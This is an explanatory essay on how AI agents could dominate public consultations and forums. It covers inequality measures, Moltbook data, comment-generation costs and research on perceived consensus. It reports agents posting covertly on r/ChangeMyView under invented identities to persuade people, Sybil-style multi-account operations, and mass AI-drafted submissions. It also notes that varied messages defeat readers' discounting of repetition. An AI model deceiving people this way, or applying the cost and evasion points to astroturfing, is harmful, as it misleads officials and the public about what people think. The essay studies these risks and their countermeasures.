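# How AI agents could come to supply most of what is said in public deliberation, and what can be done about it

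## What it means for AI agents to dominate a public discussion

Public deliberation is the exchange of information and argument about a common question before somebody decides it. Much of it now happens in writing, online. On a forum, people with a shared interest post and reply to each other, and the readers are mostly other members, many of whom never write. In a comment section, people react to an article or video, and readers came for the article or video itself. In a public consultation, a public body formally invites comments on a proposal before deciding. Officials read the comments and summarize them for whoever makes the decision. They usually publish the summary, so journalists, campaigners and sometimes judges see it too.

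AI agents can write in all of these places. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can take actions, such as filling in a form or posting, with some autonomy. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and decides its purpose, and one operator may run many agents. Agents make messages nearly free to produce. How much this matters depends on how much weight readers and officials give to the number of messages, and in principle they should give it very little.

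### A consultation is not a vote, but people count it

In law, a consultation is a request for reasons and evidence. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies making rules to accept "written data, views, or arguments" and consider the relevant ones, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *Writing adverse comments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners, says agencies must answer distinct arguments but need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, official advice to commenters, says the process "is not a vote". British practice is similar. *Part 6 Consultation* (2026), a guide for civil servants, says "a true consultation is not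 a referendum", and The Consultation Institute, which advises organisations that run consultations, says a petition, unlike a consultation, is essentially a headcount.

Comment counts still reach the public. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a ban on most noncompete clauses, which stop workers from moving to a rival, it reported more than 26,000 comments, over 25,000 of them in favour. Foley & Lardner's *Five Takeaways From the FTC's Decision to Abandon the Noncompete Rule* recounts that a federal court held the rule unlawful in August 2024 and that the agency abandoned it a year later. In LAist's *Federal Trade Commission abandons ban on noncompetes*, a commissioner who opposed the retreat still cited the 26,000 comments.

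The same habit appears in a government's own reporting in Britain. From December 2024 to February 2025, the UK consulted on whether AI developers should need licences to train on copyright works. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) reports that 88% of those who used the online survey wanted licences in all cases, and 3% chose the government's preferred option. It adds that just under a third of all responses followed templates from campaigning organisations, and that the split partly reflects how many creators replied. MLex's same-day headline, *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025), included neither qualification.

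Some scholars think officials should take some account of how many people hold a view. A commentary from the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, accepts that rules cannot be decided by popular vote, but it points out that the statute refers to "views" and argues that people's preferences are often relevant to a decision. If so, a false picture of how many people hold a view does damage even when nobody is voting.

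Even without AI agents, a small share of participants often produces most of the messages in a discussion, a pattern called participation inequality. A popular rule of thumb, 90-9-1, has one member in a hundred writing most of the content. The Consultation Institute's *Winner takes all* puts the response rate to consultations at about 1% for most decisions on local services, and adds that officials customarily discount the split for and against because normally it is opponents who respond. Organised groups add volume through mass comment campaigns, in which different signatories submit many identical or similar comments. The report by Steven Balla and colleagues excerpted in The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* distinguishes these campaigns from "malattributed" comments, which carry the names of people who never sent them.

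Agents are joining discussions where a few participants already write most of the text, and agents left to themselves do not spread the writing more evenly. The clearest data come from Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that the average agent there wrote 14.8 posts and comments in two weeks, compared with 2.3 for the average Reddit user in its sample. The busiest agent wrote 4,219, compared with a Reddit maximum of 216. Over a longer period, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that the top 1% of agents produced 31.7% of posts, while 28.7% of agents posted exactly once.

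### Messages, attention and influence

"Dominate" can mean three different things, and a discussion can show one without the others.

Message share is the fraction of a discussion's messages that comes from a given group, such as agents, and is the easiest of the three measures to count. Attention share is the fraction of reading, replies and votes that goes to that group's messages. Influence is how far the outcome differs from what it would have been without the group. It is the hardest to establish because no one can observe what would have happened without the group.

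A very large message share can come with almost no influence. In October 2023 the UK health department consulted on a "smokefree generation" and youth vaping, and it later flagged 76% of the responses as the work of bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), which details the study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, reports that the department flagged 90,835 of 118,756 responses and that nearly all of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. The department set them aside, and the ban went ahead. Maani and Gilmore could not check the flagging or find out who sent the responses, but they calculate that counting the flagged responses would have changed the headline result.

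This case may not have involved AI. The flagged submissions contained only multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions, which a simple script can do. A current model would remove that uniformity, since it can write a different answer in the free-text boxes each time.

A large volume of comments can also receive little attention. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis in which more than 93% of comments on Moltbook got no reply. In a consultation, the limit is how much officials can read. The UK government promised that a human would read every response to its copyright consultation without using AI, and about 80 officials did so, reading some 144 responses each. If they had received the vaping consultation's 118,756 responses, each would have had to read nearly 1,500. Submissions that officials end up rejecting can therefore still take attention away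 from the rest.

Influence is harder to determine. In March 2026 the UK government dropped its preferred copyright option. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons: "strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence and fast change in the sector. The number of responses probably contributed, but the report does not show how much. A good part of any such effect comes from perceived consensus, which is how much agreement a reader or official believes exists rather than the actual level of agreement.

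Influence also does not rise steadily with the number of agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and language-model agents settled on shared conventions in groups with different proportions of agents. The agents had no special role. The strength and content of the consensus, and people's sense that it was their own, changed with the proportion of agents, but not linearly. To an outsider, the result could look like a consensus that people had reached alone. A low share of messages from agents is therefore weak evidence that they have little influence, at least in small groups trying to reach an agreement.

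### Who is behind the messages

What 10,000 messages stand for depends on how many people are behind them, and agents take part in ways that give very different answers.

One operator can gain extra influence by posing as many participants, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. This happened in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members invite others to argue them out of an opinion. A research team covertly ran language-model agents there and told the moderators only after the study had ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the identities and claims to authority that the agents used to persuade people in 1,532 of their comments. On Moltbook, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, though only about 12% of the accounts ever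 posted. Li found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments, timed to within a second of one another, until the platform intervened.

Many people can each use their own agent, which is the most common pattern so far in dealings with government. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. In almost all of them, people had a model write the text and then sent it in by hand. Briefly's *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn* excerpts a Guardian story about a typical tool that, for £45, scans a planning application for grounds of objection, ranks them, and writes the letter and a speech for the committee. Chatbots may also prompt the idea by offering to draft a complaint that the user had not thought of making,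 as mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* points out. Ten thousand such letters do come from ten thousand people, although a handful of models may have supplied most of the arguments.

The count may partly reflect what officials can notice. Schmitz and colleagues observe that machine-written prose is recognizable, but an agent ticking boxes on a structured form looks just like a person doing the same.

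Finally, agents can post on their own initiative. On Moltbook an operator writes an agent's instructions once, and the software then wakes it every four hours or more to browse the forum and post or stay silent. Nobody need have approved, or even read, any particular message. Li estimated how many agents worked this way from the timing of their posts, reasoning that agents on a timer post at regular intervals and that human prompting disrupts the pattern. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous by this measure, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. A forced shutdown of 44 hours gave some support to the method, because the irregular posters came back first, as expected if people were prompting them. However, regular timing shows only that nobody was prompting each post, and the operator may still have chosen the message. None of the viral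 episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, which suggests that operators remain the main concern.

### What 10,000 comments cost

The effort of objecting to a proposal used to limit the number of objections. A person had to find the proposal, understand it, work out what sort of argument counts and write it up, and most people gave up before finishing. Schmitz and colleagues describe public services whose only protection against overload was this effort. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, similarly said in a lecture quoted in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) that AI can create legal claims for free, whereas their number used to be limited.

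Suppose a person needs half an hour to read the essentials and write a 250-word comment. Ten thousand comments written this way would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and would cost $75,000 at $15 an hour.

AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. If each comment takes 2,000 input tokens for the instructions and a summary of the proposal, and 1,000 output tokens for the comment and the model's preliminary reasoning, which is also billed, the batch of 10,000 comments needs 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives late-2026 rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and another edition from that autumn covers the small GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of that company's strongest general model.

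| Who writes the 10,000 comments | Price per million tokens, input and output | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| People, at 30 minutes each | – | $75,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $560 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $140 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $7 |

This comparison hardly depends on the assumptions. If Sol used ten times as many output tokens, the batch would cost $1,040, still under 2% of the cost by hand. Prices are also falling quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of Luna's predecessor by roughly 80% (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), which would have lowered the cost of the same batch on that model from about $80 to $16.

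The table covers only the writing. Pasting each comment into a web form by hand, at a minute apiece, takes another 167 hours and costs $2,500, far more than the text costs on any of these models. Agents can do this step too. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on a test of operating a computer.

Because AI makes writing so easy, the remaining controls act on sending, on identity, or on how officials use volume. A rate limit caps how many messages one account or address may send in a given time. A per-person quota caps how much one person may contribute, however many accounts or agents they use. Enforcing a quota requires some way to tell people apart, and one proposal is the personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real, distinct person without revealing who they are. Other designs make volume irrelevant. A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen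 by lot to deliberate on a question, so nobody gets in by writing more. Bridging-based ranking orders statements by how far people who usually disagree both approve of them, so a thousand copies from one side do not raise a statement's rank.

### The people who never wrote in

AI also makes comments easier to write, which removes a barrier that unfairly kept people out of public debate. The 2023 Brookings essay *Robotic rulemaking* notes that even people who know about a proposed rule may find the style and content of a formal comment out of reach, and that special interests tend to comment in their place. A model can turn two sentences of plain opinion into an organised comment. It can also explain the proposal first, and translate both the proposal and the reply for someone who reads the official language badly. Schmitz and colleagues add that dealing with officials is psychologically taxing,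 and that an agent can do it for someone who lacks the confidence or patience for another round. They also note that reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, before these models existed. The couple who built the £45 planning tool had spent hundreds of hours on their own objection, and they built the tool for people who, like them, could not afford a specialist lawyer.

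It is less clear how many of the new voices belong to people who had never taken part before, because submission figures do not show this. People with more money may still get the best help, since the most capable agents are paid services.

Down and Booth (2025) report a sharper objection from Paul Smith, who runs a land consultancy. Councils consult residents because residents know their area. Smith asks whether there is any point in consulting people who first decide that they dislike a scheme and then upload the documents to a model to find out why. The answer depends on what the council wanted to learn. If it wanted reasons, it should welcome a sound legal or technical ground for refusal even when a model found it. If it wanted testimony, the letter is worth less, because an official can no longer tell whether the resident noticed the flooding on the lane or the model inferred it from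 a map. The effort of writing a letter also used to give some hint of how much its sender cared, and that hint is lost when the letter takes two minutes.

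## Measuring how unequally people take part

A forum owner who finds that a few accounts write most of the messages can conclude little without knowing how unequal the forum was before agents arrived. Researchers who study online discussion measure this inequality mostly with tools borrowed from economists, who have long measured inequality in incomes.

### The measures, worked through on a small forum

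Suppose a forum has 100 writers. One posts 100 messages, nine post 10 each and ninety post one each, for a total of 280. In general, if a forum has $n$ writers and writer $i$ posts $x_i$ of the $M$ total messages, that writer's message share is $s_i = x_i / M$.

The simplest measure is the share of messages that comes from the most active 1% or 10% of writers. In the example, the top 1% is one person, who wrote 100 of the 280 messages, or 36%. The top 10% is ten people, who together wrote 190 messages, or 68%.

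The Gini index covers the whole distribution. It is 0 if everyone writes the same amount and approaches 1 as one person comes to write everything. With the writers ranked from least active ($i = 1$) to most active ($i = n$), the formula is:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\,M} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

In the example, the ninety people with one message each hold ranks 1 to 90, which add up to 4,095. The nine people with ten messages each hold ranks 91 to 99, which add up to 855, or 8,550 after multiplying by ten. The top writer, with rank 100 and 100 messages, adds 100 × 100 = 10,000. The sum is 22,645, so the Gini is 45,290 / 28,000 − 1.01, or about 0.61. The average gap between two writers picked at random is twice the Gini times the average number of messages, which here is 2 × 0.61 × 2.8, or about 3.4 messages.

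The Palma ratio divides the top 10%'s share of messages by the bottom 40%'s share. The top ten writers wrote 190 messages and the bottom forty wrote 40 between them, so the ratio is 190 / 40 = 4.75.

Finally, the effective number of participants is 1 divided by the sum of the squared message shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}$$

This measure would be 100 if all 100 people wrote equally. In the example it is 280² / (100² + 9 × 10² + 90 × 1²) = 78,400 / 10,990, or about 7, so the forum is about as concentrated as one with seven equally active members.

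These measures can disagree, so it helps to compute more than one. In *Disproportionate Voices*, a study of Korean news comments, Kim and Noh (2026) report both the Gini and the Palma ratio. They explain that two discussions can have the same Gini even though the heaviest writers cause the inequality in one and the lightest writers cause it in the other. The Gini also responds most to changes in the middle of the distribution, which the Palma ratio leaves out.

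The Gini also depends on whether it includes people who never write. If the example forum has another 900 members who only read, the Gini over all 1,000 members is 0.96, and the Palma ratio is undefined because the bottom 40% wrote nothing. The effective number is still 7, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Two published Ginis are comparable only if both include silent members or both exclude them. Most studies exclude them, since a scraper can collect only what people have posted.

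### Why to count operators instead of accounts

Now suppose one operator adds 1,000 accounts to the example forum, and each posts a single message. The operator has then written 78% of the forum's 1,280 messages. The measures give opposite results depending on whether the forum's owner counts accounts or the people behind them.

| Measure | Before | After, per account | After, per person or operator |
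|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1% | 36% | 15% | 78% |
| Share of the top 10% | 68% | 23% | 92% |
| Gini index | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Palma ratio | 4.75 | 0.66 | 29.5 |
| Effective number of participants | 7.1 | 137 | 1.6 |

After a single operator takes over the forum, the Gini coefficient per account falls from 0.61 to 0.14, because almost every account has written exactly one message. An owner who watched only this number would wrongly conclude that participation had become broader and more equal. Measuring concentration therefore requires counting messages per person or per operator.

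In most public consultations, each respondent normally submits one form, so the Gini coefficient of submissions per respondent is zero even if one operator is behind many of the forms. If one operator sent all the responses that officials flagged in the UK vaping consultation, the effective number of participants was about 1.7.

Finding out which accounts share an operator takes separate checks, which are never complete. The effective number has an advantage over the Gini here, because it can only fall as accounts are merged. Merging two accounts with shares $a$ and $b$ replaces $a^2 + b^2$ with $(a+b)^2$, which is always larger. If no account is run by several people, the effective number of accounts is therefore an upper limit on the effective number of people. The Gini gives no such limit, because merging two light accounts in a forum that one heavy writer dominates can make it fall.

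### How unequal are discussions among people?

The best-known estimate of how unequally people take part is the 90-9-1 rule, which Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in web usability, published in 2006. Under this rule, one member in a hundred writes most of the content, nine write occasionally and 90 only read. Kim and Noh say that nobody has rigorously tested it.

The first of the rule's two claims is that about a tenth of members write at all. This is hard to check because most datasets don't record silent readers, and the proportion varies with the setting. For consultations on local services, The Consultation Institute's figure is nearer one in a hundred.

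There is good evidence for the other claim, that a small group writes most of the text. Under Nielsen's rule, ten members in 100 write and one of those ten writes most of the messages, so the most active tenth of writers should produce more than half. Kim and Noh measured this share in 260 million top-level comments by about 6.2 million users of Naver News, South Korea's dominant news portal, from January 2008 to September 2020. The comments came from the 30 most-read articles a day in each of six sections. Kim and Noh ranked the users again each month by how much they had written.

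On average, the top 10% wrote 50.11% of the comments and the bottom 40% wrote 14.99%, which gives a Palma ratio of about 3.3. These shares imply a Gini of at least 0.47, because any inequality within the top, middle and bottom groups would only raise it. The bottom group's figure is less certain than the top's, because the first version of *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) gave 14.99% as the share of the bottom half of users, which would make the distribution somewhat more unequal.

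So Nielsen's "most" is about right for Naver, though only just. It holds more strongly over a longer period, because someone who comments once a year counts as a full participant in that month but falls to the bottom of a ranking over 13 years. For a separate test, Kim and Noh drew 1% of the comments from each activity group, and the sample sizes imply that, over the whole period, the top 1% of users wrote about half of all comments and the bottom 40% about 1%. Organisers comparing discussions should therefore use periods of the same length.

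The group of heavy writers is fairly stable. Of the users in the top tenth in a given month, 64.2% were in it again the next month, and 13.1% stayed in it every month for a year. Most of the inequality comes from how much this group writes. The least active 40% wrote a little over a third of an equal share, while the top 1% wrote 24 to 31 times the average, depending on the section. Naver has also limited how many comments one account may post, which would lower these figures.

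Politics was the most unequal section by both the Gini coefficient and the Palma ratio, followed by society and the economy. IT and science, and life and culture, were the most even. In every section, commenting was more unequal on more widely read articles. Kim and Noh think this is because heavy users comment repeatedly on popular stories and take the visible positions. The 2025 version adds that inequality rose in the weeks before the 2012 presidential election and around the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye in 2016, then stayed high into the 2017 election. On a political forum, participation is therefore likely to be most concentrated when journalists and politicians are most likely to look at the comments.

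A rise before an election is therefore weak evidence that agents have arrived. The natural comparison is the same section before an earlier election.

Discussions on Reddit look less concentrated. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* counted 189,838 posts and comments by 81,083 authors in five Reddit communities over two weeks in early 2026. The top 1% of authors wrote 13.5% of them, and the Gini was 0.47. About 63% of authors wrote only once, supplying roughly 27% of the posts and comments. The communities differed too much for a single figure to describe Reddit well. The Gini was 0.46 in both r/technology and r/offmychest, a community for sharing personal troubles, but 0.70 in r/consciousness. The short window probably lowers all of these measures of concentration.

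### Do the heaviest writers also change the tone?

Kim and Noh also examined whether more active users are more hostile. They trained a language classifier on labelled Korean comments to sort each sampled comment as civil, uncivil (profanity and personal attacks) or hateful (attacks on a social group). Among the least active 40% of users, 39% of comments were uncivil or hateful, compared with 56% for users between the top 10% and the top 1%, and 60% for the top 1%. Hateful comments alone made up 5.8% of comments in the least active group and 15.2% in the most active. Four other language models gave the same ordering. Korean commenters often disguise insults with abbreviations and invented words, so the classifier will have missed some hostility in every group.

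Kim and Noh then compared each news section with itself over time, across 918 section-months. When the Palma ratio doubled, hostility among the three groups was about 3.9 percentage points higher. Without this within-section comparison, the estimate is about 10 points, mostly because politics is consistently more concentrated and more hostile than other sections.

A second result counts against the simplest account of how a few dominant users could make a discussion more hostile, which is that they write a larger share of the comments. Kim and Noh split each month's change in hostility into a part due to the groups' changing shares of the comments and a part due to the same groups writing more or less aggressively. The first part would be large if that account were right, but the second made up practically all of the change, a median of 99% or more in every section. A scandal that made heavy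 users both angrier and more talkative would produce both results, and Kim and Noh acknowledge that such events could be confounding their estimate.

Kim and Noh's check for bots has a further limit that matters for agents. They checked whether the most active accounts repeated themselves, and found that few did. This would not catch an operator who spread different comments over many accounts, each of which would count as a separate, moderately active user. The true concentration per person on Naver was probably higher than the published figures.

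### Concentration in a consultation: Japan's energy plan

Consultations rarely publish how many submissions each person made, but figures are available for one in Japan. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) took comments on its draft energy plan until 26 January 2025. Forty-six people each sent at least ten comments, and together they sent 3,940, about a tenth of the total. One person sent 457. METI believes they used generative AI. It also found exchanges on X and the messaging app LINE in which people drafted comments with AI, and cases of several people working in shifts. Most of the comments opposed nuclear power.

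These details come from *Massive public comment submission with generated AI*, a translated online note about a report in the newspaper Sankei, so they need some caution. The proportion at least fits other evidence. Japan Beyond Coal, a campaign group that had urged people to comment, puts the total at over 40,000 comments for the energy plan and related proposals in *Japan’s new 2040 energy targets continue reliance on fossil fuels*. Ishii, Kameda and Kurasaka (2026) write in *Comparative Analysis of Public Comments on Japan’s Energy Policy* that generative AI has sped up the submission of comments in recent years, but they give no counts.

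The 46 people averaged 86 comments each, which is a lot for a consultation but less than an agent can produce in an hour. To see how such a group affects the measures, suppose that the total was exactly 40,000 comments and that everyone else commented once. The effective number of participants would be about 36,000 without the 46 people and at most about 4,300 with them, even though nine-tenths of the comments would still come from people who commented once. The effective number falls sharply when a few people write a lot, because it squares each person's share of the comments. Quoted alone, it would make this consultation seem more captured than it was. The 46 people's combined share, about 10%, describes the problem better. In the forum with 1,000 fake accounts, the two measures lead to the same conclusion.

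METI could do this count because each of these people sent many comments under one identity. Anyone who wants to hide this only needs to use a different name for each comment. The same 3,940 comments under 3,940 names would have looked like ordinary participation, except perhaps for the repeated wording.

### What happens when all the writers are agents

The agent-only forum Moltbook gives some idea of how agents behave when few people are involved. Several research groups downloaded its public data in the forum's first weeks, and all found that writing is more concentrated in a few accounts there than it is among people.

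*Social Simulacra in the Wild* compared Moltbook with Reddit over the same two weeks, using five communities that exist under the same names on both. The Gini coefficient was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The top 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of everything on Moltbook, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% of authors on Reddit. Two other measurements of overall activity are close to the Moltbook figure. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a Gini of 0.839, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found 0.861, using 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from Moltbook's first twelve days.

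Subject matter made little difference to how unequally agents took part on Moltbook. The Gini was between 0.77 and 0.82 in all five communities, so even the least concentrated one was more concentrated than Reddit's r/consciousness. One reason is probably that many of the same agents post in several communities. On Moltbook, 33.8% of agents posted in two or more of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of authors on Reddit. An agent on a timer can post about a topic without being interested in it.

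But the comparison with Reddit is not entirely fair. Moltbook was a few weeks old and had 5,042 authors in the sample, whereas Reddit had 81,083 and has had two decades to settle. The five communities also made up a much larger share of Moltbook than of Reddit, which makes an author more likely to appear in several of them. When the study drew a Reddit sample with as many authors as Moltbook, the overlap among the most active ones was still only about 2.4%, so the number of authors does not fully explain the difference. It is unknown how much of the pattern comes from the agents and how much from the people who configured them.

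Comments were distributed more unequally than posts. Price and colleagues found a Gini of 0.601 for posts, almost the same as in the 100-writer example, and 0.926 for comments. Two-thirds of the accounts that posted did so only once, while one account left 2,480 comments without ever starting a thread. In a forum that agents are entering, replies are therefore the first place to look, and a cap on new threads alone would miss most of the volume. The true Gini for comments may differ, because Moltbook's data feed returned at most 100 comments per post.

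Whether attention is also more concentrated depends on how it is measured. Upvotes on Moltbook were extremely concentrated. Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97.0% of them, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992. The median was 9 upvotes, and one post received 886,840. Without the 151 most upvoted accounts, the Gini was still 0.786. The earliest quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the latest quarter, though the early agents had longer to collect them.

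These votes may not reflect what agents chose to read. Only the totals are public, so outsiders can't see who voted. Security researchers also found in Moltbook's first days that the site did little to verify who was behind an account, so a few scripts could have produced a large part of the count.

Comments received are spread more evenly than comments written. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concluded that a small group wrote a very large share of the comments, but no account received more than a small share of others' comments. On this evidence, agents that write a lot do not necessarily gain a following, at least among other agents. The Reddit comparison covered writing but not votes, so it is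 unclear whether people's attention is less concentrated than agents'.

The heaviest writers on Naver were the most hostile, but Moltbook was much calmer than Reddit despite having far more concentrated participation. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* used a standard word-counting tool and found 77% fewer anger words in agents' posts than in Reddit posts, and 64% fewer negative emotion words overall. Moderators who rely on hostility as a sign that a few writers dominate could easily miss such domination among agents.

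All the Moltbook figures count accounts, and people there ran many agents each. Price and colleagues found a cluster of 14 accounts that promoted the same cryptocurrency, Nano, in the same few communities. They could not tell who ran the accounts and made no claims about it. Their data counts the cluster as 14 participants, though it should count as one if a single person ran it.

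## How a high count of messages comes to look like broad agreement

Someone who scrolls through two hundred comments gets an impression of how many people hold each view. On Naver, where a tenth of each month's commenters wrote half of the comments, that impression will be wrong unless readers correct for who wrote what. Psychologists have tested how well people make this correction, mostly with a handful of messages and no AI.

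### One person repeating an opinion

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, showed 177 University of Michigan students comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners. The comments were about whether the state should set land aside as open space, a topic the researchers had invented. Some students read one comment in favour, some read three from three different people, and some read the same three all attributed to a man called Jim. Everyone then estimated what percentage of New Jersey homeowners supported the idea.

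The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three comments from Jim and 72% after comments from three people. Jim's repetition therefore raised the estimate by about 9 points, compared with 15 for three people. Weaver and colleagues report that, averaged across their studies, one repetitive voice had 90% of the effect of three people. That figure seems to compare the ratings themselves, which are already well above zero after a single comment. Comparing the increases instead gives about 60% in this experiment.

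The pattern was the same when the researchers kept only the 137 students who correctly remembered how many people they had read, so poor memory does not explain the result. Their explanation is that a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily and so feels familiar. Familiarity is usually a fair guide to popularity, since most frequently heard opinions come from many people, but people cannot tell from the feeling who was speaking.

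Repetition misleads people less when they already know the group's views. In another experiment, 110 Harvard students read that a party member wanted a more moderate position on abortion. When the party was a fictitious Belgian one, students estimated that 43% of members agreed if they read the member make the point once, and 63% if they read the same member make it three times. When it was the US Republican Party, whose position the students knew, repetition made no significant difference to that estimate. For both parties, repetition did raise their estimate of support within the sample of members who had been asked for comments. So the students who knew the party drew roughly the distinction an official should draw between the people who wrote in and the public.

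Princeton students, who knew that their campus opposed setting up professional schools, read one student's case in favour, stated either once or three times. Repetition did not sway those who estimated campus support immediately. But among those who first spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article, the average estimate on a seven-point scale was 4.37 after three statements and 3.55 after one. The researchers think that the students still found the opinion familiar but had forgotten why.

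The participants were students who judged low-stakes questions from at most three comments. But the conditions that made the error worse are common in consultations, where officials often read comments from a community they do not know well and write the summary days or weeks later.

An operator with many accounts does not need readers to make this error. If three agents post under three names, readers see three people, as in the condition that produced the 72% estimate. The repetition effect matters more when a heavy user posts openly under one name.

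### Many voices with one source

Several people can also repeat a claim they all got from the same source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether readers notice. It measured how strongly people believed a claim, whereas Weaver measured how many others they thought believed it.

Each experiment had 240 online participants in three groups. One group read four articles arguing that Japan's economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article arguing the opposite. A second group read the same mix, except that all four positive articles cited the same expert. The third group read only one article on each side. Participants rated their agreement with the positive claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher each of the first two groups scored than the third, in this experiment and variations on it.

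| What people read | Four different sources | One source, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, only people who had said that different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear seen at a school | +23 | +4 |

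In the first three experiments, a single source cited four times was almost as convincing as four sources. Participants had noticed the repetition, since they could pick out from a list the names they had read.

These readers may have been reasonable, because four journalists might all choose the same expert if that expert is the best one. The student essays were meant to rule this out, since students could not have checked the claim themselves, but readers might still have assumed that the students had picked the most persuasive source. In the experiment in the fourth row, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources are more believable, and even they did not discount the single source by a significant amount, so the error does not come only from people who think that repetition is informative. The six-point gap could still be real, however, since only about 40 people remained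 in each group.

Readers largely ignored the extra articles only in the bear case, where four articles cited the one student who had seen the animal. People apparently do ask how a witness knows something when the answer is obvious. In a planning consultation, readers would probably discount twenty letters relaying one neighbour's sighting of a flood, but might well be impressed by twenty letters repeating one consultant's traffic forecast.

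Four articles is also a small number. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to ten supporting posts. Participants saw mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one for and one against, followed by three batches of three posts, all on the same side. Every post came from a different news outlet. For half of the participants, the outlets all cited the same expert, and for the rest, each cited a different one.

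Confidence rose about equally in both groups after the first batch. It then stayed flat for people who kept seeing the same expert but kept rising for people who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave the same pattern. The final samples were 132 and 146 people, and the data favoured a difference between the groups in how confidence changed over time by factors of about 7 and 38. Connor Desai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the effect of repeating a statement faded after five to ten repetitions, and other work in which too much repetition made readers suspicious.

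A campaign in which thousands of people cite the same report may gain little after the first few messages. A language model can easily avoid this limit by giving every message a different argument, source and personal story. Agents therefore add to perceived consensus more by making messages look independent than by increasing their number.

### Comments planted to look like public opinion

Communication researchers have tested this more directly with astroturfing, the creation of a false impression of grassroots support. One group studied comments that were planted on behalf of Russia and written to look like those of ordinary readers. According to University of Passau's *New article published*, a few such comments could be enough in the experiments to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction.

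The researchers also tested whether warning readers in advance, a method known as inoculation, would protect them. Of three kinds of warning, only the one that rebutted the comments' specific arguments worked, and its effect was short-lived. A general warning that some comments may be fake is therefore unlikely to do much, and few moderators could rebut every possible argument in advance.

Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, exposed 2,353 people to pro-Russian comments to see whether readers' own political opinions, and their certainty about them, would also change. Readers can be misled about what most people think without changing their own opinions, and an official who is misled in this way will misreport public opinion.

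### When people who feel outnumbered stop writing

Besides adding voices to one side, a flood of messages from agents can silence people on the other. In 1974 the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory, the spiral of silence, in which people fear isolation, watch which opinions those around them express, and keep quiet when they seem to be in the minority. Their silence makes the other side look larger still, so more people fall silent. People can keep quiet without changing their minds, so the silent side can be the actual majority.

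The theory is hard to test with data from a forum, because silent people leave no posts. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) avoided this problem by surveying active members of political Reddit communities. A language model proposed topics likely to be controversial in each community, including ones nobody had posted about, and members confirmed that the topics were allowed there. About 73% of those who thought they were in the minority on a topic stayed silent, and they were about half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. The survey relies on self-reports, so it cannot show that feeling outnumbered caused the silence.

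What people see online also seems to affect their judgment of public opinion less than the theory requires. *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* (Cabrera, Ross and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study which found that people's estimates shift only slightly with what they read on social media.

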